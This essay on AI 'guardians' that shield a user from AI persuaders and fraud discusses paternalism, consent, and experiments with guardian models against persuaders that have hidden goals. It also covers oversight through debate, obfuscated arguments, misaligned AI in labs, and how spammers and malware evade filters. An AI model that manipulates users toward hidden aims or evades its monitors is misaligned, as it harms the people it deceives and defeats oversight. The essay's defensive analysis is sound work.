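The usual objection to a guardian stepping in is that people must be free to meet bad arguments and judge them for themselves. This is a good reason not to hide political messages, since most of the claims that AI persuaders made in the large political experiments were true, and a reader can weigh an argument about taxes by reading it. But she cannot judge the claim about the shipment that way, because she can't work out whether a container is waiting in a port just by thinking about it. Respect for her judgement is therefore a reason to leave arguments alone, but not to leave false statements of fact uncorrected, and a guardian can correct them without hiding anything.

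The guardian can judge better than she can, but only in some ways. It can search a charity register faster, but it has no special insight into whether a man who remembers the name of her old firm is a friend, and most of a detector's flags on ordinary mail would be wrong. Croce remarks that philosophers have written surprisingly little about who may interfere. A guardian decides in private, whereas a judge excludes evidence in front of lawyers who can object, and a higher court can review the ruling. The nearest equivalent to those checks would be a log that she, or someone she trusts, could read.

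Hiding messages might not even make her beliefs more accurate. Joshi argues that a person's pieces of evidence bear on one another, so interfering with one question can distort their reasoning on others. He concludes that a paternalist needs an exceptionally strong epistemic position, which people rarely have in practice. If the guardian hid only the organiser's clumsiest messages, the ones with false urgency or a hint of anger, he would seem kinder and more consistent than he is, and she would trust him more. If it hid every fraudulent message, she might come to think that fraud was rare and be less careful on phone calls it did not monitor. I find this the most serious objection to hiding messages, but it hardly applies to labels or warnings, which add to her evidence.

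Whether the gain outweighs the interference depends on what true beliefs are good for. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock says defenders of epistemic paternalism can value better beliefs either because they make a person's life go better or for their own sake. In the first case, the guardian's real reason for hiding the message is to protect the £400 and her peace of mind, so ordinary worries about paternalism apply in full. In the second, the guardian has to explain why one more true belief about a shipment should count for more than her freedom to inquire. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* adds that true belief is not the only thing worth having. If the organiser's messages never reach her, she avoids a false belief but learns nothing about fraud, whereas reading them beside the guardian's evidence may teach her how the trick works.

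Asking first would defeat the purpose with jurors, who cannot decide whether to hear about a past conviction without learning that there is one. But the bookkeeper can agree today to rules about messages that nobody has written yet, so asking first would still work in that case.

### Consent given in advance

*Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* includes the lack of prior consent in its definition of paternalism. Its example is a school curriculum, which other people choose without consulting the pupils. On this account, a guardian that follows rules its user chose is not paternalistic, at least within the limits of what she agreed to.

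But those limits may be narrow. If she ticks a box marked "protect me from manipulation", she lets the guardian define manipulation, and careful people disagree about what it is. If she agrees to a one-day wait before any first payment to a new person, she knows exactly what will happen and can see each time it does. Her consent to delays is therefore worth a lot, but her consent to having messages hidden is worth much less, because she cannot check how the guardian uses that power. Consent to alerts falls somewhere between. She can choose who is alerted and on what occasion, but she cannot know in advance how it will feel when her nephew rings to ask about the man she writes to.

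A harder case arises when she changes her mind. Suppose that in week seven the guardian tells her that the charity has no record of the organiser. She half believes each of them. She wonders about the shipment, but she is fond of the organiser and tired of the subject, so she tells the guardian to stop interfering. Telling it to stop may have been her own idea, or he may have suggested it.

If the guardian obeys the bookkeeper at once and completely, anyone who can persuade her to give one instruction can remove her protection. If it refuses, it becomes her jailer, and if the organiser turns out to be honest, she would be right to get rid of it. Her earlier wishes are not automatically wiser than her current ones, because she chose her settings before she had heard of this man and now knows more about him. Ulysses, whom people sometimes invoke here, had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore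 his later orders, but he already knew what the Sirens were and roughly how long his ship would take to pass them.

The guardian can at least ask what she has learned since. If she has met the organiser at the charity's office, the old rule no longer applies to him. If he has only explained everything to her satisfaction, all her new information came from him, and the guardian can point that out once.

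After that, it would make sense to treat the parts of her order differently. The guardian should stop commenting on him immediately, since she is entitled not to hear its opinion of her friends. The one-day hold on payments could end after a notice period she had agreed to beforehand, say a week, and she should always be able to switch off the whole system with the same notice. A guardian that its user could never dismiss would be very dangerous if it served someone else. The notice period will not stop a persuader who has already spent seven weeks on her and can easily spend another. It only gives her a few more days in which she might mention him to somebody.

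### Changes of mind that a guardian might prevent

Critics fear that people who feel surrounded by AI propaganda will ask their AI guardians to stop their values from drifting, although neither the people nor the guardians can reliably tell drift from moral progress. These people's current opinions, including the mistaken ones, might then become permanent.

In 1788, British campaigners against the slave trade published a diagram of the ship Brookes, with rows of people packed into the hold. They meant it to shock, but it was accurate in what mattered, and it helped persuade people who were wrong about the slave trade. A detector that looked for appeals to pity and guilt would probably have flagged it, and a sugar merchant who had asked his guardian to keep his values as they were might never have seen it.

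The problem would get worse if guardians screened people from one another. A guardian might learn what each of its user's friends normally writes and treat anything unexpected as a sign of manipulation by a hostile AI. A friend who had honestly changed her mind about religion or politics could then be cut off. Her own guardian might even advise her to keep quiet about it. People would end up discussing only the changes of mind that their guardians had predicted.

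More hopeful commentators reply that a guardian can judge a message by its likely effect on the reader, without guessing whether its writer has been compromised. They also propose that people postpone the most contested moral questions until the dangerous years of AI development are over, and meanwhile tell their systems not to treat strangers' messages as evidence about what is good. That might be tolerable for a few years, but it is harder to accept permanently, because people have often improved their values by listening to strangers.

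Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* has three core principles, one of which is "mental sovereignty". It forbids the guardian from manipulating, controlling or guiding its user in any way that does not come from the user. Branwen thinks a company's terms of service, a general code of conduct for AI or an ideal of social harmony may have a place elsewhere, but not in the relationship between guardian and user.

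The principle is impossible to follow literally. A guardian influences the bookkeeper by choosing which fact to mention first and when to interrupt her, and the experiments on misleading truths showed that selection alone can change beliefs. A more modest version would forbid the guardian to pursue aims that are not hers. Auditors could test this by giving the guardian two versions of a conversation, identical except that one involves a cause its provider likes and the other a cause its provider dislikes, and counting how often it intervenes in each.

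Even the modest version does not settle what to do in week seven, because her settings and her order to stop both come from her, and the principle excludes outsiders without ranking her own instructions. It is also in tension with another of Branwen's principles, that the guardian should help its user develop. People rarely develop without some challenge to what they already think, and a guardian that only reflects its user's opinions could easily become a flatterer. She would have to ask to be challenged, and the people who most need to be challenged may be the least likely to ask.

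Forethought sees the danger as coming from the designers. It says its helpful tools have close relatives, something like "fallen angels", that constrain or manipulate people's choices. Both kinds read the user's messages, estimate risks and decide when to step in, so a company or government could turn one into the other by changing a few thresholds and rules. Forethought is inclined to think it better that people make decisions that are good by their own standards, though it admits that some of these will be bad for the world. It also warns that handing over too many decisions entirely could gradually leave humanity without power over its own affairs.

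### Dependence and loss of skill

Gabriel and colleagues say that a relationship with an AI assistant should preserve autonomy and should not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence. Both risks are real for the bookkeeper. If a guardian had replaced the organiser as the one she wrote to in the evenings, it would have recreated the problem it was meant to solve. But most of the recent evidence concerns a more ordinary kind of dependence, in which people who get used to an AI's help become worse at judging without it.

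The most relevant experiment is in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry et al., 2025). Its 67 participants, from the United States and Britain, took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged four news headlines with pictures, two real and two fabricated by AI. They then discussed these items with GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answers, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items without its help.

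With the AI's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. When participants then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of this drop came from fabricated items, which a guardian's user especially needs to recognise, while people stayed about as good at recognising real news.

The study had no group that did the same task without AI, so it does not show that AI help caused the decline. Participants may have got bored. The drop was also much smaller at the start of each session, before anyone had used the AI that day. It was 6.8 points between the first session and the last, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the decline was short-term reliance or tiredness that wore off between sessions. The experiment does show fairly clearly that, after three rounds of patient,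 evidence-based conversation, people had not got better and had learned no general skill they could use alone.

By a rough calculation, if help adds 21 points when the guardian is present and dependence subtracts 15 when it is absent, the user benefits overall only when the guardian is present for more than about 42% of the doubtful items she meets. With the smaller drop of 6.8 points, the threshold is about 24%. The two effects have different baselines, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a guardian covering her email and not her telephone could leave her worse off on the telephone without her noticing.

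The AI in this experiment was also unusually reliable, because the researchers had tested it on 55 news items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. Participants who began with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, so they were quite ready to follow the AI, but nobody measured how often they would have followed it when it was wrong. Earlier studies that Rani and colleagues review found that people often defer to an AI system even when it is wrong. Adding explanations does not reliably help and sometimes makes people defer more, because the advice looks more authoritative. The warning in the table above includes its reasons, so it could have the same effect.

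Rani and colleagues had a language model sort the conversations by tactic, then compared the tactics with how well people spotted fabricated items. Where the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to do better on their own at the start of sessions (a correlation of 0.46). Where it gave away the answer at the outset, they tended to do worse (−0.31). But while the AI was helping, guiding questions went with slightly lower accuracy (−0.18). This was an exploratory analysis of many tactics with only about 48 data points, and people who were already good at the task may have drawn more questions from the AI. Still, the pattern fits common experience of teaching. If it is right, a guardian should ask questions about a dubious news story, where a mistake does little harm and practice is useful, and say plainly what it thinks when the user is about to send money.

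Frequent warnings could also wear out her attention, and if most of them were false alarms, she would probably stop reading them. Forethought and Branwen both want interruptions to be rare, and Branwen worries that people who face too many easy questions start approving everything. Neither supports this with measurements, and how many false alarms people will accept from a personal AI is still largely guesswork.

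Both concerns are reasons for a guardian to step in rarely. If it did so only when the bookkeeper was about to pay a stranger for the first time or when someone asked to use her bank account, she might hear from it a few times a year, few enough that she would probably read what it wrote. She would sometimes be fooled in small ways by the rest of her mail, but reading it without help would keep her in practice for the calls and visitors that the guardian never sees.

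## Whether a weaker guardian can protect against a stronger persuader

The organiser may use a better AI model than the bookkeeper's guardian does. A criminal syndicate can rent the strongest model on sale for one crucial conversation, while her guardian has to read all her mail every day using whatever model she can afford. A misaligned AI might be stronger than anything she could buy. She is unlikely to make up the difference herself, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that current models already out-argue champion debaters.

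In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a general reason to hope that people with loyal AI can keep up with hostile AI. His strategy-stealing assumption, named after an argument in game theory, holds that for any strategy a hostile AI could use to gain lasting influence, people with similar resources and loyal AI have an equivalent one. If hostile AI controlled 1% of the world's resources and people controlled the rest, people could in principle divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the hostile AI, and keep about 99% of the influence. They wouldn't need to spy on the hostile AI, because their own AI would plan in the same way. The money it made would go to its owner.

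Christiano thought the assumption was mostly true, but he listed eleven ways it could fail. Two of them concern persuasion, and both apply even when the loyal AI is as capable as the hostile one.

A loyal AI takes its aims from a person, so an opponent can defeat it by changing what that person wants. If the organiser talks the bookkeeper into switching off her guardian, it makes no difference how capable the guardian was. A hostile AI with fixed goals doesn't have this weakness.

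Some ideas are also more persuasive than others. Christiano's example is a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, which might win more converts than a subtle set of values. People who hold the more persuasive view can gain influence by spreading it, and their opponents cannot do the same. He considered this the more important problem because it arises even before AI becomes very powerful. The bookkeeper faces it on a small scale, because the organiser tells her that children need her help, while her guardian has to tell her that she has lost £400 and a friend.

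### What it would cost to restrict contact

Christiano's answer to the problem that people can be changed was that they could talk to others only under tightly controlled conditions. He doubted they would accept this, and thought that cutting themselves off from other people would be a much greater sacrifice than keeping a physical distance from something dangerous.

A strict version would let the bookkeeper hear only from people she has already met and organisations whose numbers she has looked up herself. It would have blocked the organiser, but also a new neighbour, a former colleague's daughter or a real charity looking for volunteers. People with few contacts would lose the most, and they also have the most reason to answer a friendly stranger. Branwen's great-aunt accepted something like this for her telephone, but she had a daughter to screen her calls.

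It would take fewer resources to let the bookkeeper talk to anyone and limit what the conversations can lead to, for example with the one-day hold on first payments. Such a limit protects money fairly well, but it doesn't protect her political opinions, because there the change of mind is itself the harm.

Critics of the assumption also see a problem with any guardian that leaves decisions to its user. A hostile AI may plan further ahead than the user can follow, and a loyal AI that respects the user's everyday choices will respect the mistaken ones too. Christiano replied that if the user understood that the other side was gathering more useful resources, their own AI would gather them too. The critics answered that a chess player facing a much stronger machine may see that it is taking the better squares and still be unable to stop it without letting another machine choose every move.

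### Advantages and handicaps of the weaker side

Persuasion differs from chess in ways that help the weaker side. One is that a guardian can look for evidence outside the conversation. Suppose the bookkeeper is 95% sure that the organiser is genuine (odds of 19 to 1), and the guardian gets her to ring the charity, where nobody has heard of him. If the person answering would fail to recognise a genuine volunteer's name one time in ten, and a fraudster's name every time, her odds should fall to 1.9 to 1, or about 66%. A cheap model could suggest this call as well as an expensive one, and the organiser's eloquence can't change what the charity tells her.

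He can, however, change how she interprets it. If he mentioned weeks earlier that the office never knows its volunteers' names, she may think it would fail to recognise a genuine volunteer half the time. The same call would then leave her about 90% sure that he is genuine.

The guardian also has the easier task, because it only has to raise doubt. If she would send £400 only to someone she was at least 80% sure of, the call protects her in the first version of the story, even though she still thinks he is probably genuine. The organiser has to raise her confidence to at least 80% and keep it there until she pays, and delay makes this harder.

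These advantages shrink against a persuader that misleads with true statements, because checking those statements finds nothing false. Noticing what the persuader has left out takes knowledge of the subject, which gives a stronger model an advantage.

A persuader can also make an argument so long or tangled that nobody can find the mistake in it. Researchers who study debates between AI systems worry about these obfuscated arguments. If the case for an investment has fifty steps, one of which is wrong, and the guardian has time to check ten, it has a one in five chance of finding the mistake. It could instead advise the bookkeeper never to act on an argument that neither of them can follow. This is good advice about investments from strangers, but if she always followed it, she would also have to ignore a lot of sound medical and legal advice.

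Her attachment to the organiser may be the hardest handicap for the guardian to overcome. He has had weeks of pleasant conversation with her, while the guardian is a program that interrupts. She might accept that the guardian has better evidence and still side with him.

### Weaker judges and stronger models

Researchers on AI oversight have studied the related question of whether a weak judge can find the truth by listening to stronger models argue. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two strong models a story and had them defend different answers to a question about it. The judges could not read the story, but software checked whether the debaters' quotations came from it. After the debate, AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Making the debaters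 more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found more mixed results the same year in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Weak judges did better after hearing a debate than after hearing a single model argue for an answer assigned to it at random. They also did better with a debate than answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On problems such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate helped in some cases but not in others.

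Without a guardian, the bookkeeper is like a judge who hears only one advocate, and judges in these experiments did worse that way. A guardian gives her a second advocate. But the debates paired advocates of equal strength, so the truth always had an able defender, whereas her guardian is weaker than the persuader. The judges also had no reason to prefer one advocate, while she has a reason to prefer the one she has been writing to since the spring.

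### What a gap in strength would predict

Chess players express differences in strength with Elo ratings. If one player is rated D points below another, the weaker player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

If we ignore draws, a side rated 200 points lower wins about 24% of contests, because 10^(200/400) is about 3.16 and 1/(1 + 3.16) is about 0.24. A side rated 400 points lower wins 1 in 11, or about 9%.

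Whether a weaker guardian could protect the bookkeeper depends on which side has to win, and how often. The organiser makes two requests, one for £400 and one for the use of her bank account. A guardian 200 points weaker that had to win both contests would succeed about 6% of the time. If it only had to catch him once, and had an independent chance on each of 35 days, even a 9% chance per day would give it about a 96% chance overall. That figure is far too optimistic, because a guardian that believes his story on Monday will probably believe it on Tuesday. Still, the number of chances each side gets could matter more than the ratings.

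It is also doubtful that persuasion follows the Elo formula, which predicts results only from the difference between two players' ratings. In persuasion, the listener's existing opinions and the truth of the claim matter too, and general ability seems to matter less than it does in chess. Akbulut and colleagues, reviewing the large political experiments of 2025, do not count model size among the main factors in persuasion. This could help a small guardian model, but it could equally help a small persuader.

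In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how much general ability matters in debate. They estimated that oversight through debate would succeed about 52% of the time against a system 400 Elo points stronger in general ability, compared with the 9% that the Elo formula gives for a direct contest of that ability. The estimate comes from curves fitted to games between models. It also allows for a chain of overseers, each checking a slightly stronger one, and a private user is unlikely to have such a chain.

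### Experiments with a guardian beside the user

The most direct test is to give people a guardian while another AI tries to persuade them, and at least three experiments did this in 2026. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a weaker guardian. In that study, 120 people made four decisions: which of two candidates to hire, how much of their computer to open to a coding assistant, which of two business plans to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. They discussed each decision with an AI for 9 to 11 turns. The AI was honest in two of the decisions and had a hidden goal in the other two, such as selling the fund that earned it the highest fee.

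Some participants also had a guardian, which the researchers call a warden. It read the conversation and could send the participant a private note after each turn, but it could not block anything or speak to the persuader. The persuader was Gemini 3 Flash, and the guardian was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model with no special training for the job.

The persuader succeeded 65.4% of the time without a guardian and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop was between 38 and 45 percentage points in the decisions about files, plans and funds. In the hiring decision it was 19 points, which could be due to chance. The guardian's notes were specific. In the investment task, it advised a participant to stick to their own calculation of the expected return, and in the file task, it pointed out that building a website did not require access to the whole home folder.

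Such notes were possible because participants already had the important facts on their screens, and the guardian could point them back to the figures, whereas the bookkeeper has no figures to check until someone rings the charity. The persuader's general instructions did not mention a guardian, so it had no particular reason to work around one. Ten turns also gave participants little time to become attached to a stockbroker.

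The guardian also made people more cautious with the honest AI, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, the guardian often mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for steering. Some of the drop did no harm, since participants in the file task usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading a single file, instead of simply refusing.

By a rough calculation, if a wrong decision is equally harmful whichever AI caused it, this guardian does more good than harm only when more than about one conversation in five is hostile (8.6 divided by the sum of 8.6 and 35.0). If falling for a deception is ten times as harmful as missing an honest offer, the threshold is about 1 in 42. A much smaller share of most people's mail is hostile, which is another reason for a guardian to step in rarely.

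Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations to find out how strong a guardian needs to be, with a third AI model playing the user. They used 14 scenarios and seven families of models. The strongest model in each family played the persuader and the weakest played the user.

| Guardian | Persuader's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weakest model in the family, the same as the user | 13.5% |
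| Middle model | 12.8% |
| Strongest model, the same as the persuader | 10.8% |

Most of the benefit came from having any guardian, and a stronger one added only a little. Replacing the strongest guardian with the weakest helped the persuader by about 45 Elo points, or about 80 after statistical adjustment. In one model family, that was the gap between GPT-5.4, released in 2026, and GPT-4o mini, released in 2024. This suggests that a guardian's protection declines slowly as its model ages.

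The simulations probably exaggerate how much guardians help, because simulated users followed the guardian's advice far more closely than real people did. Simulated users were also harder to manipulate in the first place, but AI stand-ins can err in the other direction. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that in one test, where a model tries to talk its listener into handing over money, AI listeners may give in more readily than people would. Simulations are more useful for comparing guardians with one another. For example, a guardian that explained its concerns reduced the persuader's success by 23 points more than one that could only announce a risk. Telling the simulated user to be sceptical worked nearly as well as a separate guardian, though several guardians did better.

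### Perfect and imperfect knowledge of the persuader

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 participants asked an AI for advice on everyday topics, such as managing money, and the AI tried to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions. After its third reply, some participants saw a notice that the chatbot might be manipulating them. From then on, each manipulative reply had a tag naming the kind of pressure it used, which they could open for an explanation. Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's hidden aim without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them.

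This is the largest protective effect of the three experiments, but the interface took the tactics straight from the persuader's own plan, which no real guardian would have. The researchers had tried labelling replies from the text alone and gave up. Two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49), and an AI classifier barely agreed with either (0.01 to 0.11). The persuader also had instructions to back off when a participant resisted, whereas a determined fraudster would keep going. The result therefore estimates what a guardian could achieve if it knew exactly which tactics a fairly restrained persuader planned to use.

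Even when they could see the tags, participants offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the AI's motives in fewer than 5%. The researchers worry that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot" that reassures people enough to keep them talking to a manipulator they should leave. The bookkeeper faces this risk, because she might enjoy writing to the organiser more if she thought her guardian was watching him.

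In the third experiment, the guardian had only the text to go on. For *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built an animated dog that sits beside a chat window and barks at manipulative replies. The team included Pattie Maes, who designed the email agents of the 1990s. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with the help of GPT-4o. In ten of its 28 turns, the chatbot followed a script in which it flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed human memories, brought up a topic nobody had raised, or encouraged something harmful. The dog used Llama 3.3, an open model, to identify manipulation.

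Participants without the dog followed the chatbot's steering in 71.7% of decisions, compared with 53.7% for those who received alerts they could dismiss. In one decision, half of the unaided participants chose a hotel with worse ratings and a higher price than its neighbour, but only 13% of those with dismissable alerts did. When the dog required a written reply before the conversation could continue, participants followed the chatbot's steering in 63.0% of decisions, which the researchers could not distinguish from the rate without the dog.

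For each participant who saw dismissable alerts, the dog caught nearly nine of the ten scripted manipulations but also raised about four alarms at turns that the script left neutral, so almost a third of its alarms were false by that measure. It still helped people, even though they were no better at noticing manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and those with the dog reported no more manipulation afterwards than the others. With only 30 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, and someone should repeat the experiment with a larger sample.

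The table sets these results beside the bookshop experiment of Salvi and colleagues, in which the help came from the shop itself.

| Experiment | Help | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Private notes from a weaker AI | Persuader succeeded 65.4% of the time | 30.4% |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Tags drawn from the persuader's own plan | Belief moved 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
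| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Alerts that users could dismiss | 71.7% of steered choices followed | 53.7% |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Alerts that required a written reply | 71.7% | 63.0%, possibly chance |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | A briefing before the conversation | 71.7% | About 60%, possibly chance |
| Salvi and colleagues | A warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5%, possibly chance |

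Specific help during the conversation seems to work better than general advice before it, although these experiments differ too much for a strict comparison. Preparation may still help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), reading a general warning beforehand reduced how much an AI changed participants' views over at least three exchanges. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, playing the part of a language model in training made participants less susceptible to persuasive AI in several realistic scenarios. The exercise also improved their knowledge of AI, but that improvement did not explain their resistance, so it is unclear why the exercise worked.

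A guardian might also argue with the persuader in front of the user. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes a Japanese experiment with 480 people in which a second AI joined the conversation and objected to what the persuader had just said. The danger with a weaker guardian is that, as the title suggests, the user may give way when the guardian does. The private notes in Wachowiak and colleagues' design reduce this risk because the persuader cannot answer the guardian directly.

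### How large the gap may be

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A guardian that ran on an open model, perhaps to keep its user's mail private, would be only slightly behind the best commercial chatbot a fraudster could use. The weakest tier of simulated guardians still helped despite much wider gaps.

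The difference between models is only part of the gap. A persuader can spend heavily on the few minutes before a payment, drafting a dozen replies and sending the best, while a guardian that watches everything has to be cheap to run. A syndicate could also train an open model specifically to persuade, which the 2025 experiments showed to be worthwhile, and a ranking of general ability would not reveal the added persuasiveness. The guardian's owner could narrow the gap by using a small model for ordinary mail and paying for a strong one when somebody asks for money.

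Outsiders cannot measure the AI systems that a syndicate or laboratory keeps private. This may not matter much yet for ordinary fraud, since the scam workers interviewed in the compounds were using ChatGPT, which is publicly available. But a misaligned AI inside a laboratory could be much more capable than anything the public can buy. None of the three experiments tested a guardian against such a persuader. Their persuaders were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-4o, which were not even the strongest models on sale in 2026.

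## What spam filters, antivirus software and phishing protection show

The experiments with guardians lasted minutes or hours, and their persuaders had no chance to study the guardian and find a way round it. For more than twenty years, spam filters, antivirus programs and browser warnings have faced opponents who study them and find ways round them.

### Spam filters

The first spam filters used hand-written rules. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham found that a rule against the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly caught 1.2% of his legitimate mail. Further progress was harder, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages. He spent six months on such rules before he tried counting words. Researchers had already presented two word-counting filters in 1998, but the better one caught only 92% of spam and blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail (Graham, *Better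 Bayesian Filtering*).

Graham's method needs a collection of spam and a collection of legitimate mail. Suppose "cash" appears in 200 of 1,000 spam messages (0.2) and in 3 of 500 legitimate ones (0.006). The word's spam probability is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or 0.971. When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5. It multiplies those probabilities together to get P, and multiplies the fifteen values of one minus the probability to get Q. The chance that the message is spam is P / (P + Q), and Graham blocked anything above 0.9. On his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones.

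Innocent words count as heavily as suspicious ones. Suppose a message to the bookkeeper contains "cash", "dahlias" and "compost", and each gardening word has a spam probability of 0.05 in her mail. The two gardening words lower the chance of spam from 97% to about 8%. Graham thought that spammers could not exploit this, because the words typical of honest mail differ from person to person. In his own mail, the word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked as "a kind of password". But over five weeks the bookkeeper has shown the organiser which words are typical of her honest mail.

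To get past filters, spammers who wrote to millions of strangers misspelled words, padded messages with random text, and added innocent words, partly so that filters retrained on those messages would begin to block honest mail. According to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), lists of known spamming computers led spammers to send through botnets, which are networks of other people's infected machines, and content filters led them to use software that makes every copy of a message different. Defenders retrained their filters on the new spam, and a misspelling such as "Freee" soon became stronger evidence of spam than the ordinary word, because no honest correspondent used it.

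Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software. A figure like this can only include bad messages that the provider has recognised, at the time or after someone complained, and most of them are copies from the same few campaigns. Suppose that a provider receives a billion bad messages, a million of them written individually for their targets. If its filter caught every bulk message and missed every individual one, it would still have blocked 99.9%.

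### Antivirus software and lists of phishing sites

Early antivirus programs relied on signatures, which are sequences of bytes that appear in a virus but not in legitimate programs. Analysts found these sequences, and the company sent them to every customer. Virus writers responded by encrypting each copy with a different key, so that no two copies looked alike. Antivirus companies then searched for the part of the virus that did the decrypting, or ran suspicious programs in a simulated computer until they decrypted themselves. Some viruses were then written to stay dormant when they detected a simulation.

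Behaviour detection avoids part of this contest by monitoring what a program does. A program that encrypts thousands of personal files in a few minutes is probably ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, whatever its code looks like. Attackers have responded by misusing legitimate tools already on the computer. A guardian that concentrates on payments works on the same principle and would face a similar problem, because a fraudster can ask for something that looks like an ordinary purchase.

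Independent laboratories such as AV-Comparatives and AV-TEST regularly test antivirus products by exposing fully updated computers to several hundred live threats, and they also count false alarms. The better products usually stop around 99% or more of the threats. But the test threats are already circulating, and a careful attacker can buy the leading products and revise an attack until none of them detects it. The FBI identified 63 new ransomware variants in 2025.

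Phishing sites imitate a bank or an employer to steal passwords. Browsers protect people by checking each address against a list of known phishing sites. Automated programs called crawlers help build these lists by visiting suspicious pages. Attackers learned to show crawlers a harmless page and victims the phishing page, and to change addresses quickly. Frequent list updates help because people respond to bulk email slowly. Kanich and colleagues found that only about 10% of the visitors to a site advertised by spam arrived immediately, while another 10% came between a week and a month later. A list updated every hour would have protected most of them.

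In 2024, Google reported that the average malicious site existed for less than ten minutes, while Chrome updated its stored list of such sites every 30 to 60 minutes. Google therefore switched Chrome to checking addresses as people visit them. The browser sends part of a scrambled version of the address through another company's server, so Google can answer without learning who asked. Guardians could use a similar method to share information about a suspicious account without revealing their users' mail.

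### Fraud that the filters do not stop

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre. Reported losses reached $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The last column of the table gives the average loss per complaint.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
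| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | $44,700 |
| Business email compromise (mostly diverted company payments) | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | $123,000 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Charity fraud | 662 | $7.9 million | $11,900 |

Phishing accounts for 19% of the complaints but only about 1% of the losses. Its true share of the losses is probably higher, because the FBI may record a theft that began with a phishing email under another heading. Even so, most of the losses come from crimes in which somebody talks to the victim. In the largest category, investment fraud that uses cryptocurrency, the fraudster typically makes contact by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app and soon moves the conversation to a messaging app, out of reach of email filters.

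These figures leave out most victims. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate more than seven times the FBI's total. The FBI also linked 22,364 complaints and $893 million of losses to AI, but according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, analysts counted a complaint only if the victim mentioned AI. Victims who never realised that a machine had organised the fraud would not be included. The totals also don't measure how well filters work, since a fraud that a filter prevents produces no complaint.

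### The thin margin of spam

Graham expected filters to defeat spam by making it unprofitable. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002) he pointed out that blocking 95% of spam cuts a spammer's revenue by a factor of 20. One spammer charged $22,000 to email 250 million addresses. If filters cut the response a hundredfold, the same mailing would be worth $220 to his clients, and Graham doubted that would cover the spammer's costs.

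Kanich and colleagues measured the revenue and found it was small. They infiltrated the Storm botnet and altered some of its spam so that the links led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. About 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy produced 28 visits to the purchase page, one for every 12.5 million emails. CircleID puts the value of those sales at just over $2,700 over 26 days. Kanich and colleagues cite a market price of up to $80 per million emails sent, so the mailing would have cost up to $28,000. It could be profitable only for someone who could send it much more cheaply, for example with their own botnet. The blog post *value of spam* (2008) reports that the researchers thought the profit margin might be "meager", and quotes an estimate of $3.5 million in annual revenue for the whole operation.

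Filters contributed a lot to this. When Kanich and colleagues added their own test accounts to the botnet's mailing lists, Gmail delivered about 1 in 15,000 of the pharmacy messages to the inbox, and Hotmail delivered none. The test was short, and the study cannot separate the effect of filters from people's lack of interest in the product. But with revenue so low, any further improvement in filtering could make a campaign unprofitable.

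A fraud like the organiser's has a very different margin. Suppose that five weeks of conversation with an AI costs $1 in computing per target, which is a guess, and that a victim loses $40,100, the average for reported romance and confidence frauds. The fraudster then breaks even if one target in 40,000 pays. If guardians stopped 95% of the payments, he would still break even if one target in 2,000 would otherwise have paid. Victims who report a fraud have probably lost more than most, and fraudsters have other expenses, both of which would raise these break-even rates. But if one target in 200 would have paid without a guardian, he could lose 95% of his income and still make a profit. A guardian that did as well as a very good early spam filter would protect its own user without driving the fraudster out of business.

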